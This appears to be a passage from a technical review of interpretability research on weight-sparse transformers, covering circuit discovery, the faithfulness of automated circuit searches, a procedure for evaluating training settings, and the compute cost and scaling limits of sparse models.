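Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of connections instead. They trained models at OpenAI on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. Training starts with all the weights, and the share kept usually shrinks over the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it difficult for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

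The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar single channels) that kept the loss below a target with every other node fixed at its average value. When a sparse and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

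One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close quoted strings. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a bracket detector's output over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. This description predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a short flat one, because two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average, 0.05, as one among 20. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the description than the circuit's size is, because the search for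 a small circuit did not select for correct predictions about the complete model.

Sparser models were easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and prediction. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later tested individual weights in such models by setting each to zero and recording which predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short programs describing when the weight matters. The best program passed if it applied to at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the program applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

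| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Almost all the apparent successes in the dense models disappear when tested on new text. But even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no short description that holds up.

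### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

A search for small circuits can also find one that the network doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate, while the sensible version with "she" and "he" needed about 10 nodes.

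In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every example used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced circuits that used the wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of those same-gender examples, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

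Circuits can look smaller than they are partly because transformers rescale their internal activity between layers. Removing nodes reduces this activity, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever remains, so a few nodes can produce the effect of many. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original strength, circuits became much larger. Zhang limited the same effect and found that circuits in the most heavily pruned networks would otherwise have looked misleadingly small.

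Drori criticizes the search method, not sparse training. Drori's experiments also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful. The results therefore don't refute the quotation-mark or bracket circuits, which Gao and colleagues also checked by hand. But they weaken the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller, because that figure depends on an automatic search. A reader of Drori's post suggested a stricter test, in which a circuit counts as faithful only if it still works whichever unneeded nodes an adversary removes.

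Stability depends just as much on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal proofs, at five levels of sparsity with three seeds each. They compared circuits from a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped strongly, but many heads had tied scores and a fixed rule decided which to include. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance.

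### A procedure for finding better settings

These results suggest a five-step procedure:

1. Choose a measure that suits the purpose. Someone who wants to edit a network needs a faithful circuit, while someone who wants to monitor it may only need neurons with reliable descriptions. Track a second measure as well, in case the first improves at its expense.
2. Sweep one setting and compare networks with equal loss. This usually means training several sizes at each value. If the method involves extra training, give a control network the same extra training, since Zhang found that this alone changed some measures about as much as pruning did.
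3. Verify the circuits by ablation. The circuit should work when everything else is disabled, and the network should fail without it. Then test both on inputs that the search never used, and check that each node behaves the same way in the circuit as in the full network.
4. Repeat with new seeds, and extract several circuits from each network. Check also that the algorithm hasn't changed, because a smaller circuit may simply belong to a different algorithm.
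5. Write down how much improvement to expect in a larger network, then train one.

The decaying gain from Sager and colleagues' experiments is a good candidate for making solutions more inspectable. It gave the smallest circuits at both 256 and 2,048 neurons, and at 2,048 it did so in every seed. But networks trained with it were two or three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so the next step would be to compare the two at equal accuracy.

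### Performance and scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

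The researchers propose using sparse models to study dense ones, not to replace them. One option is to train a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3 and look for circuit patterns that also occur in dense models. Another is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned bridges that translate between their internal activity. In a first test, the researchers changed the sparse model's representation of a string's opening quotation mark from double to single and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Bridges could also be limited to a narrow but important subject, such as deception, which would take less compute.

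Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely using its ordinary feed-forward neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers should therefore measure any gain from special training against the best analysis of a normally trained model.

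A small circuit can still be hard to understand. The components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so someone might trace it without knowing the task. By contrast, the six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues found that, on harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Explaining each circuit took them about a day, and circuits for complex behaviour would be far larger. They suggest automating the work, but accept that some abilities may have no simple description.

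It is unclear how far the benefits extend to larger models. Barez and colleagues say that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is an open challenge. Sheng and Fu's models are larger, but they were trained only on short synthetic proofs and are much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models.

The effect that Sager and colleagues found also depends on ordinary training choices that vary between small experiments and language models. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Adam with coupled weight decay left 24% of the feed-forward neurons nearly unused, while AdamW left 0.9% nearly unused and reached a lower loss (1.33 against 1.38). Choosing Adam with coupled weight decay to get more concentrated circuits would therefore mean accepting a worse model, and nobody has yet measured whether its circuits for particular tasks are smaller.
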